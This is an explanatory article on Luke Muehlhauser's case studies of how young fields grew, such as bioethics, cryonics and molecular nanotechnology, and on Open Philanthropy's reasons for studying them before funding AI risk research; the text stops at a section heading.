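# Luke Muehlhauser's case studies of early field growth and Open Philanthropy's plan for building AI safety

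## Why Open Philanthropy studied how new fields grow

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) is a report by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, on how young fields develop and what philanthropists contribute to them. A field here is a group of people working on shared questions or aims, with their own institutions, meetings, publications and careers, so it can be an advocacy movement or an academic discipline. Muehlhauser studied eight fields: bioethics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines), neoliberalism, the American conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy. He chose them partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a tiny field in mid-2016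 that Open Philanthropy hoped to enlarge.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

### From GiveWell to a history project

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. The two worked at a hedge fund and wanted to give away a few thousand dollars a year as well as they could. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that they could not find out whether clean water, sanitation or malaria nets would help the most people for the money. A few years later they met Tuna and Moskovitz, who had much the same problem in giving away billions of dollars. This led to GiveWell Labs, which became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. By early 2018 Karnofsky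 was its executive director and it was giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year.

GiveWell recommends charities whose methods have strong evidence behind them. Open Philanthropy instead looked for grants that were risky and slow to pay off, but worth making because one huge success could outweigh nine failures. Such grants lack the kind of evidence GiveWell usually relies on. An evaluator can judge a charity that hands out mosquito nets by how similar programmes have done, but there are no trials of paying for a new academic discipline. As a new funder, Open Philanthropy also had no old grants of its own to learn from, so it turned to the record of other funders.

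In 2012 Karnofsky went through the best source he could find, a casebook of 100 foundation successes since 1900, and wrote up his impressions in Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy’s Success Stories*. The record impressed him, especially in medical research, although nine of his fourteen favourite cases dated from before 1950. He was surprised at how often foundations had shaped what colleges and graduate schools taught. But the casebook left out failures, so he could not tell how many disappointing grants there had been for each good one.

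The History of Philanthropy project was meant to fund better material. According to Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project*, it began with about 15 conversations with journalists, academics and think tank staff, and a rough spending limit of $250,000 for 2013. The staff wanted case studies that would separate what philanthropists did from everything else happening at the time. They also suggested a list of 20 major philanthropic failures.

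Nine commissioned case studies followed, which Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists by author:

- Ben Soskis, a historian, wrote four, on a programme of health care for homeless people, the passage of the Affordable Care Act, the founding of the Center for Global Development and the campaign for marriage equality. He also surveyed the existing literature.
- Tamara Mann Tweel studied the Pew Charitable Trusts' work on drug safety legislation, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative's part in the worldwide fall in the price of antiretroviral drugs.
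- Suzanne Kahn wrote two studies of a Washington think tank, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.
- Paul Rubinson covered philanthropy and nuclear nonproliferation. Under a separate grant to the Urban Institute he also reviewed the literature on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

Muehlhauser's report is the only study on that list from inside the organisation. He also contributed to the wider project by introducing Kahn's second study to the blog's readers (Muehlhauser 2018, *History of Philanthropy Case Study*).

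The commissioned studies favor successes, a bias Karnofsky had already noticed in the casebook. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* describes a focus on cases that looked, at first glance, like strong examples of philanthropic impact. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris the reason: there are many more ways to fail than to succeed, so a funder that depends on rare successes needs to understand them. That is reasonable, but a set of successes can't show how likely success is. Muehlhauser did include two fields that hardly grew, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

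### A think tank that began with its funder

Kahn's first study, *The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*, illustrates the project's aims. The center opened in 1981 and soon became one of the most respected left-leaning think tanks in Washington. Kahn pieced together its origins from 15 scholarly books and articles, the archive of its first funder, the Field Foundation of New York, and interviews with the people involved.

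Three days after Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, John Kramer, president of the foundation's board, telephoned Robert Greenstein, who ran the federal food and nutrition agency and was about to lose his job. Kramer offered him a grant to defend anti-hunger programmes from outside government. Greenstein set up a project with two other staff members eight days after the inauguration. When the new administration circulated its proposed cuts, he wrote short analyses of the worst ones for Bob Dole, a Republican senator. By Greenstein's account, Dole got half of the proposed food stamp cuts withdrawn.

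Reagan's budget still went through, with deep cuts to programmes for the poor. Dick Boone, the foundation's executive director, called a series of meetings to work out why the opposition had been so weak. The participants decided that antipoverty groups knew how to lobby the old congressional committees but did not understand the budget process, which Reagan had used to bypass them. The groups also could not produce analysis fast enough. Boone's associate Robert Stein wrote up the conclusions and recommended more foundation money for registering low-income and minority voters, and a new organisation to analyse budget proposals and their effects on the poor.

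Boone and Stein took the second idea to Greenstein. Stein recalled that they never considered anyone else. They let him decide whether to build the new operation inside an existing organisation or start a new one, and he started a new one. The foundation gave $175,000 at first and $150,000 for the second year, and warned that its next contribution would be much smaller. Meanwhile, Boone wrote to his contacts at other foundations and introduced Greenstein to several of them, eventually including the much larger Ford Foundation. By the mid-1980s the Center's annual budget was more than $500,000.

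Karnofsky (2016), in *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, was struck that the initiative came from the funder. Boone and Stein proposed the organisation, chose its leader and then left most decisions to him. The earlier food project also mattered because it had shown them what Greenstein could do. Karnofsky doubted that such small grants could achieve as much today, given that the Center for Global Development, which had a similar origin, started in 2001 with a $25 million commitment.

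Saying that the funder proposed the Center slightly oversimplifies its origin, though. Greenstein attended several of the meetings where the idea took shape, and his own food project was the model for it. Kahn's account of who suggested what relies heavily on interviews with Greenstein and Stein more than thirty years later. She gives much of the credit for the Center's success to Greenstein's leadership, the political moment and the organisation's habit of self-criticism. The case is good evidence that a funder can start something lasting, but weaker evidence that the funder's part was decisive.

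In *Funder-Initiated Startups* (May 2015), Karnofsky reported that he had skimmed the Wikipedia pages of ten major American think tanks and found that a funder had played a major part in starting five of them. He thought the way nonprofits raise money might explain this. Investors all want returns, so a founder with a good business plan can try many of them. Philanthropists want very different things, so a person with an idea for a nonprofit may not write it up until a likely donor appears. Even so, he regarded creating an organisation as "something of a last resort", because it takes far more work than supporting an existing one.

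### Passive and active funding

One question behind this work was how much a funder should do besides give money. *Challenges of Passive Funding* (Karnofsky 2013) describes two ends of a range. A passive funder chooses which of other people's plans to support. An active funder helps to devise the strategy, or leads the work on it, and finds partners to carry it out.

Karnofsky leaned towards passive funding, because a good grantee usually knows its field better than the funder does, and people tend to do better work on a plan they believe in. But a purely passive approach had gone badly. GiveWell Labs had considered asking large charities for their best unfunded projects. Some charities wanted unrestricted money. Others named many possible projects in very broad terms and asked which ones GiveWell liked. None had a detailed proposal ready, because charities write detailed proposals for particular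 funders.

It followed that a funder affects which ideas exist just by letting people know what it cares about. One of Karnofsky's examples was Dario Amodei, then an academic scientist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei told him that the possibility of a funder's interest, with no money promised, had prompted him to develop and pursue a plan for improving academic research.

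Two years later, in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2015) described when a funder should be active. If an issue gets little attention, the funder may have to build the field itself by holding meetings and speaking publicly about why the issue matters. If a field lacks some type of organisation, the funder may be well placed to notice, because it deals with everyone working on the cause, and it can pay to create one. Otherwise, he wanted Open Philanthropy to behave more like a board member than a manager. Muehlhauser borrowed the distinction between passive and active funding to describe the funders in his case studies.

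Karnofsky was also coming to favour patience in political giving. In October 2013, *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics* (Karnofsky 2013) listed the ways money affects policy, from lobbying and lawsuits to think tanks and elections. It suggested that the link between money and policy change is perhaps strongest when it is indirect, long-term and complex. A month later, *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2013) described an argument by the political scientist Steven Teles and his co-author Mark Schmitt. They held that openings for reform come at unpredictable times, so a funder should spend a decade or more strengthening the groups that could use one, and give much less weight to whether the desired change looks feasible today.

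He thought this view had a lot of merit, but he had two reservations. Nobody at GiveWell had checked the case studies behind it. And groups that agree with a funder now may disagree by the time they have any influence, which is a risk for anyone building a whole field.

Open Philanthropy says the history project made its staff more ambitious about hard, long-term problems. They found a surprisingly large number of cases in which a funder had led the creation of a successful nonprofit. They also came to think that helping a new field grow can bring about policy change even when no political opportunity is in sight.

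Much of that last lesson came from one scholar, Teles. His book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* was the one people recommended most often when the project began. Karnofsky then talked with him for about seven hours, according to Coefficient Giving's *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*. Muehlhauser later used the same book as his main source on the conservative legal movement. That case seems to support Open Philanthropy's earlier belief in patient funding, but it adds less support than it might because much of that belief also came from Teles.

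### How Muehlhauser made the report

Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a high priority in 2016, the year Karnofsky published his plan for the area. Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, wrote that of all its focus areas, this was the one where the relevant fields seemed youngest and where it was most likely to apply the lessons of his case studies soon.

Muehlhauser collected candidate cases from the history project's earlier work, including Karnofsky's spreadsheet of the casebook's successes and a long bibliography by Soskis. He also skimmed *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, asked colleagues for suggestions and drew on what he already knew. He became interested in neoliberalism through discussions of a 2016 article on what effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time) might learn from its rise.

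Muehlhauser chose which candidates to examine closely mostly by how much each seemed to resemble AI risk research, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and by whether good historical sources were readily available. These criteria are sensible for a funder in a hurry, but they limit what the results can show. People write histories of fields that had influence or at least attracted attention, so a field that faded unnoticed in its first five years had little chance of being included. Muehlhauser also did not explain, in the body of the report, how each case resembled AI risk research. Readers have to guess why animal advocacy, for example, belongs in the comparison, although farm animal welfare was another of Open Philanthropy's focus areas.

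Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He gave bioethics what he called a fairly thorough look, with notes pointing to particular sources. To save time, he covered the other seven fields more quickly and impressionistically, mostly without citations for individual claims. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and accepted Teles's account as a reasonable best guess after checking it against a few other sources. For the funding of geriatrics he relied mainly on a single conversation. Much of the material on animal advocacy came from a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme.

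Muehlhauser called his summary of bioethics, the case he knew best, a gross oversimplification that "might be substantially wrong", and said his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be mistaken.

Open Philanthropy published the report on 9 April 2017 and updated it that August. Muehlhauser (2017) announced it on the blog on 26 April, in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, and gave its two general findings, that the obvious ways of building a field often work and that fields differ enormously in how they grow. He based these findings partly on cases he had studied briefly and left out of the report, so readers can only partly check them against the eight published histories.

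## Fields that grew: bioethics and five other cases

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as who should get a scarce treatment and when doctors may let a patient die. Until the 1960s Americans left these questions to doctors. By the 1980s philosophers, lawyers and theologians were answering many of them, on federal commissions and in hospitals and medical schools. This is Muehlhauser's most striking example of a small amount of money followed by a very large effect.

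### How American doctors lost control of medical ethics

New treatments raised questions that doctors could not answer from medical knowledge alone. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, devised a permanent shunt that let patients with failed kidneys stay on dialysis indefinitely. His centre had far more candidates than its 17 places. *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) recounts that Scribner handed the choice to a surgeon and a group of lay people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker. They considered each candidate's income, marital status and "future potential". After a front-page article in the *New York Times*, critics called the group the God Committee. Heart transplants raised similar problems later in the decade. In 1972 the same newspaper exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had deceived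 black men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades to see how the disease progressed.

Europe had the same machines, so new technology alone can't explain why American doctors lost control. Muehlhauser relied on an explanation from philosopher Robert Baker's 2013 book *Before Bioethics*. In 1903 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main national body of doctors, rewrote its code of ethics and left each doctor to interpret it by his own conscience. For about the next 70 years, the AMA avoided authoritative statements on what the code required. When judges and officials wanted to know the profession's view on experiments on patients or turning off a respirator, doctors had no agreed position to offer.

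Scholars from outside medicine, many of them theologians or philosophers, took up these questions, first at conferences and then full-time at new research centres. By the time the government wanted experts, they had done enough work to be seen as experts. Senator Edward Kennedy argued that federal policy should come from ethicists, theologians and lawyers as well as doctors, and he helped persuade President Nixon to create a national commission on research with human subjects. The law allowed at most five of the commission's 11 members to be scientists or doctors, according to *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018). The commission's Belmont Report of 1978 based the ethics of research on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice.

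The following year, the Belmont Report's main author, Tom Beauchamp, published the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress. Medical schools were only then beginning to require some teaching of ethics, so doctors had written no competing textbooks. New doctors therefore learned to discuss ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

Courts also helped. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court let the father of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, have her respirator withdrawn, and said that a hospital ethics committee should advise on such decisions. The judges had taken the idea from a doctor's article and wrongly concluded from it that these committees were common, when hardly any hospitals had one (Heitman 1995, *Institutional Ethics Committees*).

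### How fast the change was

Muehlhauser quoted two sets of figures from Baker that make the takeover look extremely fast. Both reflect real increases but exaggerate them. According to the first set, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey in 1972 required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984, 84% did. According to the second, the share of hospitals with an ethics committee rose from 4.3% in 1983 to 60% in 1985.

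The 84% seems to come from a 1985 study that used a looser measure. According to *Bioethics Education*, an encyclopedia entry, it was the share of schools with "some form of human values curricula" in the first two years. Separate required courses were much rarer. An AMA survey cited in *Teaching Ethics in the Health Care Setting Part I* found them at 38 of 127 schools in 1982, and the number had risen only to 43 by 1989. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* (Lakhan, Hamlat and colleagues, 2009) reports that about 100 schools, including some of those 43, covered ethics within other courses. Most students were therefore probably taught some ethics. One reason is that the body that accredits medical schools, which the AMA co-sponsors, began requiring some ethics teaching in 1985.

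The figures for hospitals come from two different surveys. The 4.3% is for hospitals with more than 200 beds, while the 60% comes from a separate series. Within that series, the share of responding hospitals with committees slightly more than doubled in two years, from 26% in 1983 to 60% in 1985.

Much of the pressure on hospitals came from government. In 1983 the Reagan administration issued the Baby Doe rules, which treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as illegal discrimination. Hospitals' and doctors' associations wanted local committees, not federal investigators, to review such cases. The AMA called for voluntary ethics committees in 1984, which doesn't fit well with Baker's picture of an association that stood aside. From 1992 the main hospital accreditor required an ethics committee or something similar.

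Heitman's figures also suggest that a legal requirement could help ethics committees spread. Maryland made them compulsory in 1987. Two years later, 55 of 63 Maryland hospitals surveyed had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia. The law probably explains much of that gap, but 14 of 18 hospitals in Washington, D.C., which the law did not cover, also had committees.

### What the early money bought

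Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with money from funders including the Rockefeller Foundation, John D. Rockefeller III and the government's National Endowment for the Humanities. It hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started the field's leading journal. In 1977, a year after the Quinlan ruling, it held a conference on what hospital ethics committees should do.

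The Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University began in 1971 with $1.35 million from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It built a research library, taught classes, edited an encyclopedia and made television programmes. The clearest link between the foundation's money and its results is the institute's early hiring of Beauchamp, who drafted both the federal principles and the standard textbook.

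Muehlhauser thought the funders had done most of the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much came of it. His impression was that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, though he said it was hard to be sure. The effects of outside demand and philanthropy are also hard to separate, because the senator who pushed for the commission belonged to the family whose foundation had paid for the Kennedy Institute.

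### Checking the explanation against Britain

Baker supported his argument with the contrasting case of Europe, where he wrote that medical societies kept control of ethics because they never gave it up. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities and involved no bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, which avoided the kind of public argument that Scribner's committee had caused.

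Chadwick and Wilson, a bioethicist and a historian, describe a British history that fits this only up to about 1980. Britain had a scandal of its own in 1967, when the doctor Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, about dangerous experiments that patients had not knowingly agreed to. Ministers replied that ethics was a matter for the profession. Doctors kept their authority partly because politicians, judges and philosophers were content to leave them alone. That changed in the 1980s, and doctors lost much of their authority without first abandoning the subject. Margaret Thatcher's government wanted outsiders to scrutinise the professions, and in 1982 it chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. Doctors and scientists were a minority of the inquiry's members. By the late 1990s, more than a dozen British towns and cities had university centres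 for bioethics and medical law.

Even in America, silence may have been only part of the problem. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* summarises the historian David Rothman's account of congressional hearings at which medical witnesses told politicians that outsiders were not competent to judge and that the hearings were a waste of time. In Rothman's view, this resistance helped to produce commissions on which doctors were outnumbered, which suggests that the profession lost its authority because it refused to share it.

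The historian James Mohr, in *Robert Baker, Before Bioethics*, found Baker's argument largely persuasive. His main criticisms were that Baker never settles who counted as a member of the medical profession and gives almost no evidence on whether formal codes changed what ordinary doctors did. Baker's more recent *Making Modern Medical Ethics* gives much more credit to dissenters and whistleblowers, such as Peter Buxtun, who helped to expose the Tuskegee study. Maehle (2025), in *Robert Baker, Making Modern Medical Ethics*, accepts that organised medicine did not plan the rise of bioethics, but thinks some readers will put more weight on changes in American health care and on the Hastings and Kennedy centres.

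Muehlhauser's outline holds up reasonably well. Its weakest part is the idea that an empty space was enough, because the scholars also needed politicians and judges who wanted someone other than doctors to fill it.

### The conservative legal movement

Conservatives who wanted to change American law in the 1970s faced a well-funded opponent. The Ford Foundation had given seed money to at least 20 liberal public-interest law firms, which are non-profits that bring cases to change the law, according to a review of Teles's book in Philanthropy Daily. Conservative donors spent millions of dollars on firms of their own but achieved little. They had organised the firms by region, which tied the firms to local businessmen who dropped their free-market principles whenever a state rule helped their own companies.

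In 1980 Michael Horowitz described these faults in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He told donors to organise by issue, work near Washington, rely less on business and compete with liberals for students and professors. Many foundations took the advice, though funding was still shifting in the 1990s. Two later firms, the Institute for Justice and the Center for Individual Rights, won important Supreme Court cases at a far higher rate than the older ones. This is about as close to a comparison as Muehlhauser's report comes, because the same movement tried two approaches with very different results. The comparison is loose, since the later firms also argued before more conservative judges.

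Law and economics was one part of the movement that had not needed rescuing. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and later a similar programme for judges, which 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and became its largest funder, paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted them too. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics. Conservative law students founded the Federalist Society in the early 1980s to hold debates, and it grew into the movement's main professional network.

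Teles thought the most general lesson was to be honest about failure. He also noticed that change came more from new organisations than from reformed old ones, and that funders made many bets on people they knew well without insisting on measurable results. Much of the benefit was a by-product. Judges went to Manne's seminars because they found them interesting, and the network grew out of that. Teles warned people not to copy the Federalist Society, because it was a response to problems conservatives had at the time.

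Trusting one's own judgement of people works for funders who judge well, and Teles was writing mostly about funders whose bets had succeeded. Schambra, who worked in the field, was less impressed by conservative foundations in general. In his 2006 talk *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, he said he thought they had mattered but had not been decisive, because liberal reform had started to fail in the 1960s, before most conservative think tanks existed.

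### Patient donors, one large foundation and many small ones

Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and smaller government, is the best argument for patience. It began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. The economist Friedrich Hayek then persuaded its supporters to focus for decades on academics, journalists and think tanks rather than the next election. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and the prevailing economics seemed to have failed, the neoliberals had an alternative ready, and Thatcher and Reagan soon took office.

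Muehlhauser doubted that other movements could repeat this. He suspected that the biggest reason for its success was that its policies favoured large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Schambra, from the other side of politics, similarly argues that wealthy businessmen would have paid for defences of the free market in any case. A field that benefits people with no money, or future generations, could be as patient as Hayek but would lack donors with the same financial interest in its success.

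American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, had no such movement behind it. In the early 1980s it was a small specialty, though a very large generation was approaching old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work to build up the field. It paid for research centres, doctoral students and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It worked with grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, far more money than went into bioethics. Muehlhauser had little doubt that geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, though he noted that some grants disappointed and that the federal Veterans Administration may have done even more.

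Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mostly through many small donors. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution among the problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave seed money to nearly all the new environmental organisations, but played almost no part in the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day in 1970.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, one of the environmental movement's greatest legal victories, was partly an accident. Senator Henry Jackson wrote it with almost no help from the major environmental groups, which thought little of it at first. Its vague wording on environmental impact statements was nearly dropped from the bill. Activists later realised that they could sue agencies over those statements, and the courts read the wording broadly.

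A book helped animal advocacy grow in the way that a foundation helped other movements. When Bollard asked roughly 40 leaders of the movement what had first drawn them in, more than half named Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Animal advocacy organisations also used one victory to win others. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States helped to win a vote in California against cramped cages and crates for farm animals. It then announced plans for a similar vote in Michigan, and farmers there lobbied for a state ban on a slower timetable to avoid an expensive campaign. The movement's history also shows that growth may not last, since it declined for much of the first half of the twentieth century.

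### Do the obvious methods work?

Muehlhauser found that the obvious ways of building a field often work. These include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres for an academic subject, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for an advocacy movement. He also found that fields differ greatly in who funds them, how active their funders are, and how much of their growth comes from their own efforts rather than outside events.

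A few very different cases are enough to show that fields differ, so that finding is easy to accept. The evidence for "often work" is thin, because that is a claim about frequency and six of the eight published cases are fields that grew. Nearly every successful academic field has conferences and fellowships, but failed fields may have had them too, and Muehlhauser had no comparable set of fields without such funding.

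The other difficulty is that outside events helped these fields grow. Bioethics had Tuskegee and the Quinlan case, neoliberalism had the economic crisis of the 1970s, and environmentalism had a sudden change in public opinion. In each case, the funded work may have determined who benefited from the opportunity but not created it. Funders can still pay people to prepare, which is why Hayek's allies and the early bioethicists were useful in a crisis. But the same grants could have produced very little in a quieter decade, and then nobody would have written a history of them.

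Some of the best evidence against relying on the obvious methods comes from fields that grew. Funding public-interest law firms was an obvious move for conservatives because it had worked for liberals, yet for years it mostly failed. The method was sound in general, but its results depended on who ran the firms, where they were, and who funded them. The claim that obvious methods "often work" is compatible with this, but it gives a funder little help in telling a good version of a method from a bad one.

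Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, the two fields that hardly grew, show that decades of enthusiasm and some philanthropic support are not enough to build a field. But their central technical claims may be wrong, in which case fellowships would not have helped, and their early advocates appealed to the public before they had done much scientific work. Neither case shows what happens when a funder pays for the usual centres and fellowships in a promising subject and the field still doesn't grow. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to list the fields that funders tried to build and follow all of them, including the ones whose histories nobody wrote.

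## Fields that stalled: cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the freezing of legally dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonicists pump protective chemicals through the body, cool it slowly and store it in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. The physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularised the idea in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Half a century later, only about 250 people had gone through the procedure, by Muehlhauser's count. The news service Inside Science gave a similar figure and a minimum American price of about $28,000.

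Eric Drexler outlined molecular nanotechnology in a 1981 paper. Engineers would design proteins that work as tiny machines, use those to make better machines, and use the better ones to build things to exact atomic specifications. In a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called the better machines assemblers and predicted that they could make almost anything the laws of nature allow. By 2017 his proposal had attracted little money or scientific interest, and the US government's large nanotechnology programme had mostly left him out.

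Muehlhauser thought both fields had made the same mistakes. Their advocates went to the general public before they had done much scientific work, and journalists gave them plenty of attention. This annoyed scientists in the nearest established disciplines, chemistry and cryobiology (the study of living things at low temperatures), who felt that real research deserved the attention more. Some wrongly assumed that the attention had brought in money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these disciplines, even though chemistry and cryobiology were the obvious places to find recruits and research funding.

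The scientists responded with what sociologists call boundary work, which means trying to control what counts as science and to keep outsiders from calling their work science. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this much affected how fast the fields grew.

### Cryonicists and cryobiologists

Muehlhauser took most of his examples of boundary work against cryonics from Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the war's "generals" and warned readers about his prejudices.

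By Darwin's account, cryonicists and cryobiologists were on good terms at first. In July 1968 a New York cryonics group had to freeze its first patient at short notice, and the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, later a harsh critic, gave practical advice by telephone. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted research money from the group and wrote a column in its newsletter. But by early 1970 colleagues had pressed every cryobiologist on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory board to resign. Karow believed he had lost a place on the editorial board of the discipline's journal because of his involvement.

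The conflict became much more serious about ten years later. Darwin reports that Harold Meryman, president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened to boycott a company that made storage vessels unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. The company gave in, and for nearly a decade cryonicists had no reliable commercial supplier. Darwin's source was an anonymous manager, so this story is hard to check.

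There is better evidence for other episodes. In 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's funeral regulator, asking it to investigate cryonics organisations and end their "illicit activities". Cryonicists obtained the letter ten years later through a freedom of information law. In 1985 the Society's board told its journal not to publish two abstracts by cryonicists. Darwin says the research, on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, was unrelated to cryonics. The minutes he quotes give harm to the Society as the reason for the decision and record ten votes in favour and one abstention.

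The best documented episode is the Society's 1982 bylaw on membership. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, by the blogger ciphergoth (2010), reproduces the bylaw, a policy statement and several drafts. The texts all come from the website of Alcor, a cryonics company, but cryobiologists wrote them. The contents page of the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) also lists a section on denying membership, with the same number as the 1982 bylaw.

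The bylaw let the board, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in the expectation of reviving them. About 395 members were eligible to vote; 46% did, and 92% of those approved the new bylaws.

The drafts give the cryobiologists' side. In one from September 1981, the writer accepted that scientists might someday preserve whole mammals and defended research towards that goal. But no one had yet reliably preserved even a single animal organ, and he argued that freezing corpses taught scientists nothing. He wrote that charging people tens of thousands of dollars for it bordered on fraud. Darwin threatened legal action, and the Society left the mention of fraud out of the final statement, which called the practice "an act of faith, not science".

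Peter Mazur, a director of the Society, was more concerned with its reputation. In a letter to the Society's lawyer around 1986, he worried that any association with "body-freezers" would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. He also mentioned the publicity cryonics attracted and the fees cryonicists charged. David Pegg, a specialist in preserving organs, complained that the media ignored his serious work in favour of cryonics. Both complaints support Muehlhauser's point about publicity.

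Muehlhauser's point about disparagement fits the cryonics case less well. Darwin wrote that cryonicists criticised cryobiologists only mildly, and never personally, until at least the mid-1970s, and became aggressive in the mid-1980s, after the Society had acted against them. Darwin had an obvious interest in describing his own side as patient, but Muehlhauser gave no examples of earlier insults.

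Cryonicists also damaged their own reputation. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (Shoffstall 2016) is a history of the movement up to 1979, based on archives that few outsiders had seen. The Cryonics Society of New York collapsed in 1974. In 1979, nine abandoned and decomposed bodies were found in the California society's underground crypt at a cemetery in Chatsworth.

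Persidsky wrote his letter the following year. Darwin's informant among the cryobiologists blamed the bylaw on a slide show Darwin gave at the Society's 1981 meeting, which was rumoured to have included pictures of heads being cut off. But any cryobiologist who had heard about Chatsworth already had a good reason to keep away from cryonics.

### How Drexler helped win money for other people

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the government programme that left Drexler out, began under President Bill Clinton, although Muehlhauser wrote that George W. Bush created it in 2003. The White House fact sheet *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (21 January 2000) announced a request for an extra $227 million for nanotechnology, an increase of 84%. In 2003 Bush signed a law on the programme, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which required a review every three years.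 The first review was the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

Given the correct date, Drexler's best-known dispute came too late to explain why he lost the money. The magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed his exchange with Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, in December 2003. By then the programme was almost four years old, and Smalley had helped persuade Congress to fund it.

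Drexler had also helped by making predictions that brought nanotechnology to politicians' attention, according to the historian McCray's *Will Small be Beautiful* (2005). Senator Al Gore heard Drexler testify in 1992 and was enthusiastic. In 1998 Clinton's science adviser told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

Scientists worked hard to separate their research from Eric Drexler's. One critic called his ideas "nanoreligion". Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, set out to remove the exaggerated claims from the field and built support for a programme of more conventional research.

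Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, similarly concluded that futurists' stories made officials and the public receptive to nanotechnology. Scientists then applied the word to many kinds of existing research on things 1 to 100 billionths of a metre in size, and pushed the futurists aside. The study drew on interviews, congressional hearings, 52 issues of the newsletter of Drexler's Foresight Institute and 262 news items from the journal *Science*.

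Early publicity therefore helped nanotechnology a great deal, though it did very little for Drexler's version of it. This complicates Muehlhauser's lesson, because advocates who make an idea famous may help raise money for it and then lose control of what it means. The people who take it over may be best placed to do the research.

Professional resentment was only one reason for keeping Drexler out. Salon (2003) described a commercial camp that wanted investors to think about products available soon and hear less about tiny robots destroying the world. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazines also did boundary work by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into a fight between two camps.

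The technical argument was about how an assembler would hold atoms. Smalley had objected that it would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. In *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that his machines, like enzymes, neither had nor needed such fingers, and pointed to 20 years of technical publications. The New Atlantis (2004) took his side and wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

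Drexler's publications also complicate the claim that publicity came first. His 1981 paper appeared five years before the popular book, although his detailed technical analysis, *Nanosystems*, didn't appear until 1992, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. He had theory from the start but lacked a laboratory result.

### Perhaps the ideas were too doubtful

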